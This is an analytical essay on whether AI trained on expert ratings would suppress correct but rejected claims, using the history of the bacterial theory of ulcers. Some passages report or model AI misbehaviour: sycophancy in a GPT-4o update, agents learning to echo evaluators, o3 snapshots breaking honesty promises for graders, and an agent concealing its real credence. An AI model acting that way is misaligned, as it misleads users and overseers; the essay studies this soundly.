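# Overturned expert consensus as a test for AI trained on expert approval

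## What does the test ask?

Many AI systems learn partly from human approval: people rate a system's output, and training makes highly rated output more likely. For technical questions, experts are the obvious raters, and this works well as long as they are right. But experts have sometimes been wrong together. Most specialists of their day rejected the bacterial cause of peptic ulcers, continental drift, and hand washing in maternity wards, and later evidence showed they were wrong about all three. The test for AI trained on expert approval is to work out what an AI rewarded by those experts would have said and done about such a claim while they still rejected it, given only the evidence of the time.

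Suppose that in the summer of 1984 a physician whose patient has a recurring duodenal ulcer can consult an AI trained on the ratings of the leading gastroenterologists of the day. She has just read Marshall and Warren (1984), *Unidentified curved bacilli in the stomach of patients with gastritis*, in the *Lancet* of 16 June. The paper reported on biopsies from 100 patients at Royal Perth Hospital in Western Australia. Marshall and Warren had found curved bacteria in 58 of the patients, including almost all of those with ulcers, and thought the bacteria "may be an important factor". The prevailing view, as The Clinical Times summarises it, blamed ulcers on excess acid, stress, diet and a vulnerable stomach lining, and held that the stomach was too acid for bacteria to live in. The physician asks the AI whether bacteria cause ulcers.

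### How ratings become a reward

The model's answer depends on how its developers used the gastroenterologists' opinions in training. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, developers start with a language model that can already answer questions. Second, they show raters two or more answers to the same question, record which one the raters prefer, and use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores any answer. Third, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers' software adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers use a reward model because training requires far more scores than a panel of gastroenterologists could give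 by hand.

The usual way of fitting it, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, *r*:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose nine in ten raters (an invented figure) prefer the claim "excess acid causes ulcers" to "bacteria probably cause most ulcers". The best fit then scores the acid claim ln 9, or about 2.2 points, above the bacteria claim. This calculation uses only the share of raters who prefer each claim, so the gap would be the same if they had preferred the acid claim because it was true.

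Lambert notes that the answer raters choose is often not correct, only better than the alternatives they were shown. His intuition for why the method works so well is that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The 1984 case fits that intuition poorly, because the specialists have both answers in front of them and pick the wrong one.

Real AI systems are trained on more than human approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reward signals from various sources, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. Developers also now train heavily on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, which can be graded without anyone's opinion. The AI in the 1984 scene is a simplified case, an approval-trained agent, meaning that its only training reward is the rating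 that human overseers give its outputs, or the rating that a model predicts they would give. This case is worth studying because it isolates the effect of training on approval.

### "If he considered it at length"

The idea of steering an AI by approval alone is older than the chatbots. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later helped to develop RLHF, proposed it in 2014. His text, Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, has two characters: Hugh, a human overseer, and Arthur, the agent. For every action open to him, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it "if he considered it at length", and then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In symbols:

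chosen action = argmax over *a* of E[Hugh's rating of *a* after long consideration]

Christiano contrasted this with the more familiar picture of an AI that pursues a goal in the world. He argued that a machine with a slightly wrong goal may end up working against its owner and hiding it, whereas Arthur with a careless Hugh merely behaves carelessly, which people will notice and fix. But Arthur does something only if it looks good both to him and to Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of what he does. Christiano's example is chess, where the best player makes moves that are actually good, whatever Hugh thinks of them. The bacterial answer in 1984 is similarly good, but Hugh doesn't recognize it.

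Hugh's long consideration is hypothetical, so Christiano could be generous with it. The Arbital text allows Hugh powerful computers, many assistants, very long stretches of time and even the benefit of hindsight. The answer in the ulcer case depends largely on how much of this Hugh is given. With hindsight, he knows about the bacteria. Arthur has no hindsight, so to predict Hugh's rating he must estimate from the evidence of 1984 how the question will turn out, which is what the physician wanted him to do.

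But when Christiano worded the question as one might put it to a machine, he gave Hugh "a few hours". In that time a gastroenterologist can read the *Lancet* paper twice and call a pathologist, but he can't treat a group of patients and wait to see whose ulcers return. Christiano kept the period short because someone who thinks for a very long time may end up with different priorities or become convinced that he lives in a simulation. A few hours is close enough to ordinary life for the result to be predictable, but it may be too short to change the mind of someone who has believed for thirty years that acid causes ulcers.

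Immediate approval is the rating experts give at the time, after ordinary consideration. Reflective approval is the rating they would give after long, well-informed consideration. Christiano's rule requires reflective approval, while current training mostly uses immediate approval. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe RLHF as relying "predominantly on immediate assessments of isolated interactions", and Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, make the same complaint.

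Both groups tried to measure the difference. Liang and colleagues trained two versions of a shopping chatbot, using a language model in place of a human judge. One version learned from verdicts the judge gave straight after the conversation, the other from verdicts it gave after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase. Then 200 real people each used one version. Users rated the first version 3.74 out of 5 immediately, but 2.65 after learning whether the product met their requirements. Users of the second version rated it 3.69 and then 3.71. A developer who looked only at the immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second version.

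The evidence from everyday use is thinner. Gebreegziabher and colleagues had eight people rate their own chatbot conversations over two weeks, then rate 71 of them again an average of 44 hours later. Trust ratings changed in 40 of the 71 conversations and fell in 32. Trust was the only one of five measures to change by a statistically significant amount, and only barely (p = 0.045), so chance could account for it. The interviews are more useful. Participants mostly changed their minds because they had tried the advice or checked it elsewhere, and time alone had little effect. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on a chatbot's answer, then learned from a colleague that the policy had been repealed.

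All of these raters could quickly find out the truth, and none of them was judging a disputed scientific claim. A shopper learns within minutes that the television isn't 8K. In June 1984, no comparable fact about ulcers was available to the gastroenterologists, and more reading and thinking would not have produced one. Whether reflective approval works as a remedy therefore depends heavily on what "well-informed" includes. If it means having carefully read what has already been published, the experts may not change their minds. If it includes knowing the results of experiments that nobody has run, the agent has to predict those results.

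Immediate approval can also go wrong in a simpler way, by favouring whatever is agreeable. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model using, among other changes, an extra reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulses. Users in a small trial before launch had liked it, and the company released it even though some expert testers had felt it was slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The experts' unease was a better guide than the users' approval, which illustrates why developers want expert ratings.

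### What makes a case fair

An outsider's vindicated claim is a usable case only if most recognised specialists at the time rejected it. If they had never heard of it or were evenly split, their ratings would not have pushed the agent firmly in either direction. There must also have been evidence for the claim at the time. Someone who blamed ulcers on bacteria in 1950 on a hunch would have been right, but an agent that agreed with him would only have been lucky, and training should not aim to produce lucky guesses.

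The claim must also have held up afterwards, at least in its main point. A claim that meets both conditions is a correct dissent, and one that experts rejected and later evidence contradicted is a mistaken dissent. Partial vindication counts because scientists with a good central idea are often wrong about the details, and a stricter rule would leave hardly any cases.

Finally, the agent must see nothing later than its date. This is hard to arrange because it applies to the raters as well as to the text the agent learned from. A gastroenterologist of 2026 who tries to rate answers as her predecessors would have done in 1984 knows which answer turned out to be right, and her ratings will probably show it. For a fair test, the date must be late enough that there is evidence for the agent to weigh. It must also come before the resolution date, the approximate point by which most experts in the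 field had changed their minds, because after that the ratings already favour the right answer. For ulcers, June 1984 is near the start of this window, when one striking paper was in print and the decisive work was still to come.

A set of cases that meets these conditions can show whether a given reward lets correct dissent through, suppresses it, or lets it through in a weaker form. It can't show how often dissent is correct, because it includes only cases in which the dissenters turned out to be right. Suppose experts reject a hundred claims, of which five are right. (The real share is hard to estimate.) An agent that sides with every dissenter scores five out of five on the test and misleads its users about the other ninety-five claims. A good score on correct dissent therefore means little until the same agent has also been tested on a fair sample of mistaken dissent.

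### Four things to do with a rejected claim

An agent in the physician's situation can respond to a rejected claim in at least four ways, and the same reward may score them quite differently. Asking only whether the AI would have got it right is too blunt to distinguish them.

- It can assert the claim: yes, bacteria cause most ulcers.
- It can report a probability, also called a credence: there is perhaps a 30 per cent chance that bacteria are a main cause.
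- It can recommend an experiment: give antibiotics to half of a group of ulcer patients, and compare how many relapse.
- It can act on the claim, by prescribing antibiotics to the patient in the consulting room or, if it controls a research budget, by paying for the trial.

Assertion is the most dramatic of these and probably the wrong one to hope for. Asserting the claim outright in June 1984, on the strength of one paper, would have gone beyond the evidence. Marshall and Warren themselves wrote "may be". An agent that declined to assert the claim hasn't failed the test, provided it did something better than dismiss it.

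The agent can state a probability, which lets it report the prevailing view and still tell the physician that the question is open. But the probability is useful only if it tracks the evidence. Raters who are sure that it should be close to zero may mark down a reply of 30 per cent as a plain mistake.

Experts can approve of testing a claim without believing it. A gastroenterologist who thinks there is a 5% chance that bacteria cause ulcers might still rate a small, cheap trial highly, if only to settle the matter, or might call it a waste of patients and money. What we should conclude about agents trained on expert approval depends largely on which reaction was more common in each historical case.

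Christiano noticed that an agent trained on approval can ignore the stakes when it chooses an action. In an example in the Arbital text, Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it will collapse, and he believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives a rating of 1 to whichever action is actually best and 0 to everything else, Arthur drives, because driving is 99 per cent likely to be the best action and the rating does not reflect how bad a collapse would be. Christiano's remedy was for Hugh to mark down risky behaviour and to let his ratings reflect how good or bad each possible outcome is. The same flaw can lead an agent to dismiss a rejected claim that is worth acting on. An agent rewarded only for the answer most likely to be right will drop a theory that it gives a 30 per cent chance of being true, even where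 acting on the theory means a course of antibiotics and ignoring it means years of a recurring ulcer.

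## What would an agent rewarded by experts do with a claim they reject?

We can start with a simple model in which the agent has credence p = 0.7 in the rejected claim and the experts all have credence q = 0.05. Both figures are illustrative. A credence of 0.7 in the bacterial theory would have been rash in June 1984, but a high number makes the disagreement easy to see. The agent has already taken the experts' opinion into account in reaching 0.7. If it trusted the gastroenterologists completely, its credence would also be 0.05 and there would be no conflict.

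### Assertions and probabilities

Suppose the agent's reward for a statement is the probability that experts assign to it. "Bacteria do not cause most ulcers" then gets 0.95 and "bacteria cause most ulcers" gets 0.05, so the agent denies that bacteria cause most ulcers. Its own credence, p, doesn't affect the choice, and it would give the same answer if p were 0.99. The agent's medical knowledge helps it here only by helping it predict what gastroenterologists think.

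*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion when their pay depends on the supervisor's subjective evaluation. In Prendergast's model, a firm may do better to give up incentive pay altogether because that keeps its workers honest, but the developer of an approval-trained agent doesn't have that option.

Asking for a probability looks fairer. The usual way to score one is by its squared error. If the agent reports x, its penalty is (1 − x)² if the claim turns out true and x² if it turns out false. In 1984 nobody can look up the outcome, so the experts use the penalty they expect:

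expected penalty = q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x² = (x − q)² + q(1 − q)

The penalty for reporting 0.7 is 0.05 × 0.09 + 0.95 × 0.49 = 0.47. The penalty for reporting 0.05 is 0.0475, the lowest available, because the last term is the same for every report and the squared term is zero only when x equals q. Even reporting 0.3 brings a penalty of 0.11, more than twice the minimum. So the agent reports the experts' credence as its own.

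Squared error is a standard tool for getting honest forecasts. It is a strictly proper scoring rule, which *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012) defines as one under which a forecaster maximises the expected score if and only if the forecast is honest. That guarantee assumes that facts settle the score. A weather forecaster who thinks rain is 70 per cent likely works out her expected penalty using her own 0.7, because the weather will settle her score. Her best report is therefore 0.7. When the experts' opinion settles the score, q replaces p in the formula, so the best report is the experts' credence.

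| Response | Score if the experts' opinion decides | Score the agent expects if facts decide |
|---|---|---|
| Deny the claim (higher is better) | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Assert the claim (higher is better) | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Report 0.05 (penalty, lower is better) | 0.0475 | 0.6325 |
| Report 0.7 (penalty, lower is better) | 0.47 | 0.21 |

In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) wanted to score forecasts immediately, even on questions such as whether humans will have travelled to Mars by 2030. They therefore scored each forecast against a proxy for the outcome, such as the average of everyone's forecasts. They proved that squared error against a proxy rewards honesty if and only if the proxy is unbiased, meaning that its expected value equals the forecaster's own probability. In the ulcer model, the agent believes 0.7 and expects the proxy to be 0.05, so the proxy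 is heavily biased.

Witkowski and colleagues concede that a proxy built from people's forecasts will always be slightly biased in practice, but add that a forecaster could exploit the bias only by knowing it, which they think is perhaps unlikely. That assumption is reasonable for volunteers in a forecasting tournament but poor for an approval-trained agent, which gets a very large number of ratings to learn from. Their preferred proxy would also increase the bias here. It pushes the average forecast away from 0.5, because that had improved accuracy on geopolitical questions, and their setting would turn the experts' 0.05 into about 0.003.

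According to the survey *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), scoring people against a consensus can encourage honesty if each of them regards the consensus as a better estimate than their own. An agent should probably regard expert consensus that way on most medical questions. The scoring becomes a problem only on questions where the agent has good reason not to, and this test is about those questions.

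Human experts feel similar pressure to agree, although some have a reason to resist it. *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* cites earlier work suggesting that forecasters with a reputation to protect stay close to the likely consensus, while those with a reputation to build may exaggerate outcomes they expect the consensus to understate. An ambitious young doctor can hope to be famous in twenty years for having been right, but an agent whose ratings arrive the same afternoon gains nothing from being proved right later.

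### When experts would pay for a test

Experiments come out better. Suppose a trial of antibiotics would bring a benefit of 100 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, and that it costs 2 either way, in the same units. If the experts rate proposals by expected net benefit, they approve the trial when

q × benefit > cost, that is, when q > 2/100 = 0.02

At q = 0.05, the expected benefit is 5 and the trial is worth 3 after costs, so the experts approve it, though they are still 95 per cent sure it will find nothing. At q = 0.01, the expected benefit is 1 and they turn it down. The agent, with p = 0.7, would put the expected benefit at 70, but its credence again has no effect on the rating.

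Experts would approve of the assertion over its denial only if they thought the claim more likely true than false, but they would approve of the trial if they gave the claim at least a 2 per cent chance of being true. If they put that chance between 2 and 50 per cent, an approval-trained agent would tell the physician that bacteria don't cause most ulcers and also recommend the experiment that could prove its raters wrong. The same inequality applies to treating a patient straight away, but the numbers differ, so experts might approve of a cheap, safe course of antibiotics but would reject a risky one.

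This result depends on experts rating proposals by expected benefit. If the experts instead gave all-or-nothing ratings, as in the bridge example in the Arbital text, the agent would get 0.05 for the trial and 0.95 for skipping it, so it would skip the trial.

The figure of 100 also rests on the assumption that the trial would detect the effect and that doctors would then change their practice. If the chance of both were only 30 per cent, the benefit would shrink to 30 and the threshold would rise to about 0.067, so a q of 0.05 would no longer clear it. Even if the bacterial trial clears the threshold and is worth 3, an agent that picks the highest-rated use of a research budget would pass it over for a trial of a new acid-lowering drug that the same experts value at 10. Clearing the threshold is therefore enough if the physician asks whether this trial is worth doing, but it may not be if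 she asks how to spend the money.

A trial that does go ahead can change the reward itself. Suppose it succeeds 90 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 5 per cent of the time if it is false. By Bayes' rule, one success raises the experts' credence from 0.05 to 0.49, and a second, independent success raises it to 0.94. At that point the raters favour the assertion they used to mark down. Experts who started at 0.01 would reach 0.77 after the same two successes, but they would not have approved the first trial. (Real experts may also blame the trial for a surprising result instead of updating on it, which would slow all of this down.)

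Historians can check whether sceptical experts funded, performed or allowed tests of the claim, but they can't directly measure whether the experts' credence was nearer 5 per cent or 1 per cent.

### Why more raters don't help

Collecting more ratings reduces only the errors that raters make independently. If each expert's rating of the bacterial claim is 0.05 plus a personal error, typically about 0.03, due to tiredness, a misread sentence or a dislike of the prose, then the average of 100 experts will typically be within about 0.003 of 0.05. A larger panel measures the experts' belief more precisely, but that belief is still 0.65 away from the agent's.

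More precise ratings can even put the dissenting answer further behind. In the earlier example, nine in ten raters preferred the acid answer, which put it 2.2 points ahead. Suppose the tenth rater's choice is a random slip, and the developers reduce the noise by having nine raters vote on every comparison. The acid answer now wins more than 99.9 per cent of the comparisons, and the best-fitting gap grows to about 7 points.

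Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries only as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. If J experts all correlate with one another to the same degree ρ, the equivalent number of independent experts is

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

As J grows, this number approaches an upper limit of 1/ρ. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites studies that found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between medical experts. At 0.76, ten experts are equivalent to about 1.28 independent ones, and a hundred to 1.31. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because competent experts also agree when they are right, and the formula is most informative when ρ measures agreement in their errors. Still, it shows how quickly the benefit of adding raters shrinks.

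Broomell and Budescu attribute the agreement to experts' tendency to have similar training, see the same data and use similar methods. They model an expert's opinion as a weighted sum of the available clues plus some noise, and find that the correlation between the clues is central to agreement. If every test and textbook in a field points towards acid, experts who weigh them quite differently will still agree. Broomell and Budescu also report a result by Wallsten and Diederich for the extreme case, in which all the judges share one underlying probability and differ only by random error, as the experts in the ulcer model do. Adding judges then doesn't help the average distinguish true claims from false ones.

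Replacing the humans with language models doesn't remove the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. By the same formula, applied to their errors, the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges with the same error rates would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that varying the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

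Kohli estimates that panels of ten humans would do about twice as well, at 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. But Kohli took the majority verdict of 100 human annotators as the correct answer, so any mistake that most of them shared, which is the only kind that matters for this test, would have counted as correct.

Changing who the raters are can alter the result even where changing their number can't. If nine experts in a pool of ten have a credence of 0.01 and the tenth has 0.7, their average credence is 0.079. If the developers average the ratings, the trial comfortably clears its threshold of 0.02, but the assertion still fails. Even one such dissenter in fifty would be just enough for the trial to clear it. If the developers use a majority vote instead, the trial loses nine to one and the dissenter has no effect.

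### Experts who reward more than agreement

So far the experts have rated statements only by whether they believe them. Real experts sometimes give high marks to an argument they don't accept when they mark students' essays, referee papers or sit on grant committees.

Suppose the rating gives weight w to the quality of the argument and the rest to the experts' credence. Suppose also that a routine denial scores 0.5 for quality and a well-argued, outright assertion that bacteria are the cause scores 0.9. The assertion gets a higher rating than the denial only if w exceeds about 0.69, so the experts would have to care more than twice as much about argument as about truth as they see it. Few patients would want a medical adviser trained this way, since it would also learn to argue well for false claims.

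But the agent has a third option. It can say that most specialists blame acid, set out the evidence for bacteria, and describe the trial that would decide between them. The experts agree with nearly every sentence in this answer, so it might earn 0.95 for truth and 0.9 for quality, which would beat the routine denial at any positive w. Even a small weight on quality is therefore enough to get the minority case in front of the physician. But if she then asks how likely the agent thinks the claim is, the squared-error calculation applies again, and it replies 0.05 instead of giving its own estimate.

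Rewarding candour about uncertainty is of limited help because raters can't see the agent's credence, p. They can only reward an answer for sounding unsure, and an agent that privately agrees with them can sound unsure as easily as one that doesn't. If the bonus makes 0.2 the best-rated report, agents with credences of 0.05 and 0.7 will both say 0.2. The physician hears an answer that sounds more open-minded but contains no more information. Raters may also not reward uncertainty at all. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that they penalise answers that admit uncertainty and reward fluent, confident ones, so models learn to assert by default. Its examples, such as invented authors and journals, show confidence without knowledge, but they don't by themselves establish that raters caused it.

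*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) poses a more serious challenge to the model. It describes an evaluator with only partial knowledge who compares answers from two systems, one with access to the relevant data and one that is guessing, and tries to pick the better-informed one. The informed system's best policy is to report truthfully, and the guessing system varies its answers instead of always saying what the evaluator expects. The intuition is that if guessers always gave the expected answer, a surprising answer would be a sign of real information.

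Experts who thought this way would treat the agent's dissent as evidence and rate it above 0.05. How far above would depend on how much they trusted the agent. At q = 0.05, the odds against the claim are 19 to 1, so they would rate endorsement above denial only if they believed the agent was more than 19 times as likely to endorse the bacterial theory when it is true as when it is false. If they believed it was 14 times as likely, their credence after hearing the agent would be 0.42. Denial would still get the higher rating, though the trial would pass easily even in a tight budget. Experts might well trust a system that much if it had laboratory results they hadn't seen. But in 1984 the agent has read the same *Lancet* paper as they have, and they would more likely conclude that it had misjudged the paper.

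### What the trained model might do instead

The agent in the model always takes the action with the highest expected rating, but training on ratings doesn't have to produce such an agent. Most questions that experts rate are not in dispute, and on these "say what is true" and "say what the experts believe" lead to the same answers. A model that had learned the first rule would look the same in training as one that had learned the second. With p = 0.7, the truth-telling model would endorse the bacterial theory when it first encountered it, and the other would reject it.

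In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two theorems about questions whose answers the evaluator may be unable to observe, as the gastroenterologists were unable to observe the cause of ulcers. In the first theorem, the evaluator makes mistakes during training in a pattern the agent can learn. Every agent capable enough to get the highest possible training reward in all circumstances then says what the evaluator believes. In the second, the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method doesn't favor some equally capable agents over others, it may produce either an honest agent or one that imitates the evaluator.

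In the ulcer case, the outcome depends on whether the training data included disputed claims. If gastroenterologists had rated hundreds of answers about unorthodox theories and marked them all down, including the correct ones, the pattern would be easy to learn and the simple model's result would hold. If the ratings covered only settled medicine, the agent might still endorse a claim that experts reject. The theorem doesn't give a probability for this, and real training methods probably favour some kinds of agent over others.

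Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend more on what it believes the grader wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model taken during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained copies of each snapshot on invented documents that described the grader as rewarding either honesty or finishing the task. Then they gave the copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. Copies of a late snapshot broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when trained to believe that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent of the time when trained to believe that it rewarded honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

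These were automated graders of coding work, and released models get further training, so the numbers don't transfer to a medical adviser rated by specialists. They are still evidence against assuming that a model will settle on the truth by default when truth and approval usually coincide.

Finally, the agent could keep its credence of 0.7 but say 0.05. The reward doesn't discourage this, because experts rate only what the agent says, and the agent may have formed its view from the medical literature before anyone rated it. Training would then have suppressed the correct dissent without destroying it, and a different reward, such as one based on ratings given years later, might still bring it out. Until then, the physician can't distinguish this agent from one that read the *Lancet* paper and was unconvinced, since both tell her 5 per cent.

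## How would it have handled the claim that bacteria cause ulcers?

An approval-trained agent's answer would have depended on the year. Doctors first saw spiral bacteria in human stomachs in the nineteenth century, but in 1984 most gastroenterologists still rejected the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. By 1994 a US expert panel was recommending antibiotics. The agent would have changed its answer when its raters changed theirs, so the question is whether they did so later than the evidence warranted.

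### 1954: the wrong stain

In 1940 two American doctors, Freedberg and Barron, reported spiral bacteria in up to 37 per cent of the stomach specimens they examined after surgery. They used a silver stain, which makes the bacteria easy to see. They often found the bacteria in stomachs with an ulcer or a tumour, but rarely in those of patients whose only ulcer was in the duodenum, the first part of the intestine. This weakly supported the theory that bacteria cause ulcers, but was evidence against the theory for duodenal ulcers.

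Palmer (1954), in *Investigation of the Gastric Mucosa Spirochetes of the Human*, looked for the bacteria in 1,140 samples of stomach lining taken by suction through a tube, and found none. He concluded that earlier observers had seen bacteria from the mouth, which multiplied only after death or close to an ulcer. Marshall and Warren (1983), in *Unidentified curved bacilli on gastric epithelium in active chronic gastritis*, pointed out that Palmer had not used a silver stain. With ordinary stains the bacteria are faint and easy to overlook.

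The size of the study made the result look decisive. Later researchers estimate that more than half the population carried the bacterium at the time. Suppose half of Palmer's samples contained it, and his method revealed it in only one in a hundred of those. On average, he would still have seen it about six times, with only about a 0.3 per cent chance of never seeing it. His method must therefore have missed nearly every case, and ten times as many samples would not have helped.

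An agent rated by the gastroenterologists of 1954 would have put the probability that bacteria cause ulcers near zero and recommended the usual treatments. Both were reasonable on the evidence. But anyone who compared the two studies could have noticed that only the one that used a silver stain found bacteria. Staining a few dozen of Palmer's samples with silver would have cost very little. The agent might not have suggested it, because its raters showed almost no interest in the question for the next twenty years.

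### A trial that Greek officials refused

John Lykoudis, a general practitioner in a small Greek town, decided in 1958 that ulcers were infectious and began treating them with a mixture of antibiotics. Physician Kimball Atwood tells his story in Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy*, drawing on a sympathetic biographical chapter. Lykoudis claimed to have treated 30,000 patients with nearly perfect results, though his surviving notes don't record how each patient fared. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his manuscript in 1966.

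In 1967 Lykoudis proposed a test to the Greek health minister. Eminent professors would treat 100 ulcer patients at a state hospital, 50 with his pills and 50 conventionally. He wrote that he could understand why the authorities refused to approve his remedy, but not why they refused to test it. They turned him down, and the following year the Athens Medical Association fined him for distributing an unapproved medicine and advertising his method.

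This casts some doubt on the idea that sceptical experts will approve a cheap test of a claim they give even a few per cent chance of being true. Either the Greek professors put the chance lower than that, or they were judging Lykoudis and his unlicensed pills more than the experiment. Atwood thinks Lykoudis was probably treated unfairly, but also explains why officials might have taken him for a quack. Lykoudis never saw or grew the bacteria he blamed, and when officials asked him to identify them, he couldn't make a good case for any known species. His main evidence was that his patients got better, which promoters of worthless cures also claim. An agent in 1967 should not have believed him on that basis, but it should have recommended the trial, and its raters would probably have marked it down for doing so.

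### 1984: the *Lancet* paper and the drink

By June 1984 the evidence was much better. Flexible endoscopes had made it easy to take fresh samples from living patients, and the laboratory in Perth had grown the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*. The laboratory's first 34 attempts had failed, partly because staff threw the dishes away after two days. The 35th succeeded because staff left the dishes alone over the Easter holiday.

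In their study of 100 patients, Marshall and Warren found the bacteria in 38 of the 40 whose stomach lining was actively inflamed and in only 2 of the 31 with no inflammation. The philosopher Paul Thagard, who traced the theory's reception, reports that all 13 patients with duodenal ulcers carried the bacteria. Of the other 87 patients, 45 (52 per cent) did. If the ulcer patients had carried them at the same rate, the chance of finding them in all 13 would have been about 1 in 5,000. Thagard's *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (1997) is also the source for most of the trial results below.

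The link between ulcers and bacteria was very unlikely to be a coincidence, but Marshall and Warren acknowledged that a study of this kind could not prove cause and effect. The bacteria might have moved into stomachs that were already damaged, or into stomachs where antacids had weakened the acid. Marshall and Warren looked for signs of this and found none. At least 27 of the 58 carriers had no ulcer, so the bacteria alone were not enough to cause one.

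Their paper also contained a good argument for a trial. Acid-reducing drugs healed ulcers but did not stop them from coming back, and the inflammation and bacteria remained after healing. The only ulcer drug that doctors thought reduced relapses was a bismuth compound, and it killed the bacteria. They answered the objection that nothing could live in stomach acid by explaining that the bacteria sat beneath a layer of mucus, where conditions were close to neutral.

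The next month Marshall, who had already failed to infect pigs, tested part of the claim on himself. An examination first showed that his stomach was healthy. According to the Lasker Foundation's *Gut Feeling*, his assistant scraped two dishes of bacteria into beef broth, and Marshall drank it. Within about a week he was vomiting and had foul breath, and a biopsy showed inflammation and the bacteria.

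Marshall was trying to meet Koch's postulates, the traditional conditions for proving that a microbe causes a disease. Researchers must consistently find the microbe in patients with the disease, grow it in a pure culture, and then produce the disease with that culture. His experiment met the third condition for gastritis (inflammation of the stomach lining), though only in one person. It didn't meet that condition for ulcers, because he never developed one, and the gastritis cleared up without treatment. But most carriers never get an ulcer, so the fact that he didn't was only weak evidence against the theory.

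In 1983 the Australian Gastroenterology Society turned down Marshall's report for its annual meeting, although it accepted 59 of the 67 submissions. Specialists in *Campylobacter*, a similar group of bacteria, heard the work at a workshop in Brussels that year. They quickly accepted that a new bacterium lived in the stomach, but were more reluctant to accept that it caused ulcers. Martin Blaser, an infectious disease specialist, thought Marshall's 1983 talk was "the most preposterous thing I'd ever heard". David Forman, a cancer researcher, called Marshall's wider claims about stomach disease "totally crazy".

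However, Forman also thought the hypothesis was worth trying to disprove, and his later work persuaded him that the bacterium was a major factor in ulcers and stomach cancer. Blaser became a leading researcher on it. Thagard reports that other sceptical gastroenterologists were curious enough to start their own research programmes. These people rejected the claim but still wanted to test it, so an agent they had rated would probably have told the physician the claim was false, put the chance that it was true at around 5 per cent, and recommended a trial.

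### The trials

Marshall, Warren and their colleagues ran the first major trial in Perth in 1985 and 1986 and published it in 1988. They randomly gave 100 patients who had both a duodenal ulcer and the infection either the acid-reducing drug cimetidine or bismuth. Each patient also received either the antibiotic tinidazole or a placebo, which made four groups.

| Result | Infection gone | Infection still present |
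|---|---|---|
| Ulcer healed | 92% | 61% |
| Ulcer back within 12 months | 21% | 84% |

These figures from Thagard compare patients whose infection had cleared with patients whose infection had not, and the researchers did not assign patients to those groups at random. Patients who cleared the infection may have been healthier or more careful about taking their pills. Such differences would not easily explain a gap of 63 percentage points in relapses, but a sceptic could fairly ask for more evidence.

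David Graham's group in Houston then compared ranitidine, another acid-reducing drug, with ranitidine plus bismuth and two antibiotics. All 47 patients whose ulcers healed on ranitidine alone were still infected, and 95 per cent relapsed. But the combination treatment again included bismuth. Walter Peterson, an American gastroenterologist, objected in 1991 that bismuth might protect the stomach lining directly, in which case killing the bacteria might not matter. Bismuth also darkens the stools, so patients could guess which treatment they were taking.

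An Austrian trial published in 1993 addressed his point by leaving out the bismuth. By Thagard's account, ulcers recurred in 85 per cent of patients on ranitidine alone and in 2 per cent of those who also took two antibiotics. These figures, too, may compare patients by whether their infection had cleared rather than by treatment, and that would exaggerate the benefit somewhat. Acid still mattered, since a Dutch trial in 1995 found that bismuth and two antibiotics cured 83 per cent of patients without an acid-reducing drug and 98 per cent with one.

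In February 1994 a consensus panel of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients with the infection. The panel considered the sharp fall in relapses the strongest evidence that the bacterium played a causal role, and noted that the evidence was weaker for stomach ulcers than for duodenal ulcers. John Graham argued in the *Lancet* in 1995 that the panel should not have recommended treatment while Koch's postulates remained unfulfilled for ulcers. But doctors already accepted bacterial causes for leprosy and typhoid fever, which researchers could not fully reproduce in animals either. Curing a disease by removing the microbe also tests whether the microbe causes it, and for ulcers this was the more practical test.

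Marshall and Warren received the 2005 Nobel Prize for discovering the bacterium "and its role in gastritis and peptic ulcer disease". The prize came too late to have much effect on the agent's ratings.

### Were the experts stubborn?

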